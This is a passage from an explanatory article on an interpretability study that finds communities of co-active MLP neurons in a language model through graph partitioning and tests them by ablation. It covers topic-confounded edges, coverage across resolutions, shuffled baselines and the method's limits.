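This z-score is approximately √*N* times the phi coefficient, the correlation between the two neurons' appearances. With ten million prompts, √*N* is 3,162, so the cutoff of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025. A pair with a correlation of 0.1 has a z-score of about 316 on ten million prompts but 100 on one million, so γ = 256 would join these two neurons only on the larger corpus.

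### Edges from a shared topic

The assumption of random prompts fails whenever neurons appear more often on certain subjects. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of all prompts, but only in the mathematical quarter of the corpus, and independently of each other there. Each appears on 4% of those 2.5 million prompts, so they appear together on 4% × 4% × 2.5 million = 4,000. The formula gives an expected count of 1,000, so *z* is about 95 and the two neurons get a strong edge, although they have only a topic in common.

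A milder preference for mathematical prompts also passes the cutoff. If each neuron appears on 2% of mathematical prompts and 0.67% of the others, the joint count is 1,333 and *z* is 10.5.

Nor does a high γ reliably remove such edges, because the same pattern gives common neurons much larger z-scores than rare ones:

| Share of all prompts with each neuron | Expected joint count | Joint count if both appear only in mathematics | *z* |
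|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 95 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 16,000 | 190 |

At γ = 128, a set of neurons like those in the last row would still form a community, but a set like those in the middle row would not.

A null model that preserves more degrees would not solve the problem, because it would still spread each neuron's appearances across all topics. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks* (Catalano and Mantegna, 2026) compares the hypergeometric formula with a randomization that keeps the exact degree of every node on both sides of a bipartite graph. In sparse graphs, the main error in the formula's expected count comes from unequal degrees on the side opposite the nodes being compared. Here that side is the prompts, and every prompt has exactly 150 neurons, so this error is absent.

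Calculating the expected count separately for each topic and adding up the results would help. In the example, this gives 4,000 for the mathematical prompts and 0 for the rest, so *z* falls to 0. Tumminello and colleagues did something similar by testing pairs of genomes separately on each group of equally widespread genes. They could not divide their data on films and actors this way, and warned that some of the resulting links would be false. For a language model, the three sources of text would be an easy first division, but web pages alone cover far more than three topics.

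Some topic edges may also be worth keeping, because neurons that respond to football may share a function, such as jointly raising the probability of football vocabulary. The graph does not show whether two neurons work together in this way or are unrelated except for their subject.

### From edges to tested communities

Shilov and colleagues divided the graph with the Leiden algorithm and the Constant Potts Model at six values of γ: 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. They then removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appear on the lists for more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

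They tested these candidates on new prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token. To measure the damage, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predicted probabilities before and after,

KL = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is a token's original probability, *q* is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the model was certain of one token and now gives it a probability of 50%, the KL divergence is about 0.7. If it now gives that token 82%, the divergence is 0.2. These are the two thresholds in the tests:

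| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the "always on" ones | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the "always on" ones | KL of at most 0.2 |

The layer test checks that a layer affects the prediction. If it did not, removing all its neurons would not harm the prediction, and any community would seem sufficient. The test also shows that the "always on" neurons cannot maintain the prediction by themselves, which matters because they stay active in the sufficiency test.

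A community does not have to pass the tests in all its layers. The researchers list the layers that contain its neurons and try every unbroken stretch of that list, which means 21 stretches for a community with six layers. They call a prompt "explained" if any community passes all three tests on any stretch. This is a weaker sense of "explained" than it may seem, because a single layer is enough, and the attention heads and all the other layers keep running.

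### Coverage at different resolutions

On about 8.9 million held-out prompts, the communities explained at least one layer's contribution 10.3% of the time. A single community explained at least four layers together 8.7% of the time, and at least twelve 3.3% of the time. When communities were limited to 16 neurons instead of 128, they still explained at least one layer's contribution 6.7% of the time.

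No single resolution came close to the full figure. From their sweep of 14 values of γ, the team calculated the coverage of every possible subset:

| Values of γ | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| 256 (best single value) | 5.74% |
| 128 and 512 (best pair) | 8.13% |
| 128, 256 and 512 | 9.03% |
| The six used in the study | 10.28% |
| All 14 | 10.37% |

The gains suggest that different behaviours depend on groups with very different densities, or on groups whose topics inflate their z-scores by different amounts. Very high values of γ added almost nothing. Under the standard formula, γ = 2,048 would require an average correlation of about 0.65 between a community's members.

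Choosing the six values on the same prompts used to evaluate them could have inflated the result, but this bias seems negligible. A search using only the prompts from which the graph was built selected the same six values and gave a coverage of 10.21%.

### Real and shuffled communities

Because there are thousands of communities and many stretches of layers to try, some prompts would by chance count as explained. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities within each layer. The shuffled communities have the same sizes and layers as the real ones, but group the same neurons at random.

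The paper compares real and shuffled communities in a smaller run, with a graph from one million prompts. The first 10,000 real communities explained 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled ones explained 2.91%. The paper also compares the shuffled figure of about 3% with the 10.3% from the main run, but they come from different graphs, so the comparison within the smaller run is fairer.

Part of the 2.91% coverage in the shuffled communities probably comes from single neurons that can account for a whole layer's contribution. The shuffle keeps each neuron in its layer, so such a neuron will usually pass the tests in whatever community it is placed in, and it would do the same in the real communities. The other seven percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together, so they are the best evidence that the graph adds information beyond a list of important neurons.

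The same run compared ways to choose the five neurons per layer. Choosing them by the derivative alone lowered coverage from 9.94% to 6.31%. Choosing them by the activation alone lowered it to 2.72%, and two variants of that score did about equally badly. Communities of neurons that are only active together explained slightly fewer prompts than shuffled communities of influential neurons. This result is a reason for caution about the many studies that build their graphs from activations alone, although it comes from one model and one set of tests.

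### Six neurons for "an"

One community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended with the article "an". It apparently promotes words that start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues looked closely at the six neurons from the introduction, which belong to this community and lie in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14.

Prompts on which a community has already passed the tests are a biased sample, so they drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without regard to the test results. Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original top prediction, which averaged 0.57, changed by 0.42 on average. When they instead kept the six neurons and four "always on" ones and ablated the rest of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median KL divergence was 0.053. The six mattered less in stock phrases such as "to give you an", where the model can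 predict "example" without them.

Ablating nearly everything in the six layers, including the community, gave a median of 3.15, which is less damage than ablating the six neurons alone. Without those six, the other neurons in the layers seem to push the prediction further in the wrong direction.

To see how the six work together, the team took 100 prompts on which they pass the tests and tried all 64 subsets, with the other MLP neurons in those layers ablated except the "always on" ones:

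| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace each other. If each neuron performed a different necessary step, removing any one of them would make the circuit fail.

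Not all communities are like this. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A community can therefore pass every test because of one or two neurons, while the others contribute little. The researchers tested subsets for only four communities, so it is unclear how many of the thousands they found really work as groups.

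### What the other communities do

Most of the behaviours are narrow. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classified the 5,281 communities found at γ = 256 that explained at least ten prompts. It assigned 42% to common phrases, such as the "each" in "each other", and another 20% to suppressing particular words. For example, two neurons in layer 29 suppress the word "fraction".

Grammar communities make up 3% of all communities but account for 15% of the prompts that communities explain, because choices such as "is" or "are" come up constantly. Retrieval and computation communities, which include those for addition and multiplication and the one that copies names, make up about 4% of the total and account for 3% of the explained prompts. Topic communities promote vocabulary about subjects such as football or abstract algebra. They make up 9% of the total and account for 3% of the explained prompts,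 so at least some groups with a shared topic measurably affect the output. Shilov and colleagues caution that the labels may be wrong or too broad.

The list may reflect the method as much as the model, because looking only at the last token favours behaviours in which the final word or two determine the next one. In a sum such as "2+5=", some neurons may process the numbers where they occur and others may add them at the end. The method can detect only the second group.

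### False communities and missed ones

The causal tests protect well against false communities. If two unrelated neurons share an edge because both respond to mathematics, keeping them while ablating the rest of their layers will usually ruin the prediction. Groups that pass by accident should be about as common among the shuffled communities, so the pass rate of the shuffled communities puts a rough upper limit on how common they are.

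The team has no comparable safeguard against missed communities, because it can only test groups that the Leiden algorithm has already found in the graph. It notes that a real group may be absent because too few prompts involve it, the scores miss its neurons, or the algorithm splits it. About 90% of the held-out prompts remain unexplained, and the team cannot determine how many of the model's predictions on them depend on small groups that it failed to find.

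Redundant neurons are more likely to be missed. The score estimates the effect of removing one neuron while all the others stay in place, and for each of the six "an" neurons that effect is close to zero. They still ranked in the top five in their layers often enough to be found, but an equally redundant group might be missed in a layer where other neurons have larger individual effects.

The analysis would also miss widely distributed computations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Ablating a small part of such a group would do too little damage for that part to pass the necessity test, and a list of five neurons per layer could never include all of a large group in one layer.

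Another limit is that each neuron belongs to only one community at a given γ. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version of the same model that promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. If it works with different neurons in the two cases, any single partition has to separate it from one of those sets. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only between communities of different density.

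Shilov and colleagues found the communities sensitive to the choice of prompts as well as to γ. This is consistent with the nearly equal coverage on old and new prompts, which shows that a given set of communities also applies to new text. A graph built from other text might still produce a different set.

Known groups of neurons give a rough estimate of how much the method misses. The method found an addition community with eight neurons in layers 18 and 19, while the earlier search, which started from arithmetic tasks, had found 28 in layer 18 alone. Researchers could repeat this comparison for other behaviours whose neurons they have already located by intervention, and count how many of those neurons fall in the same community.
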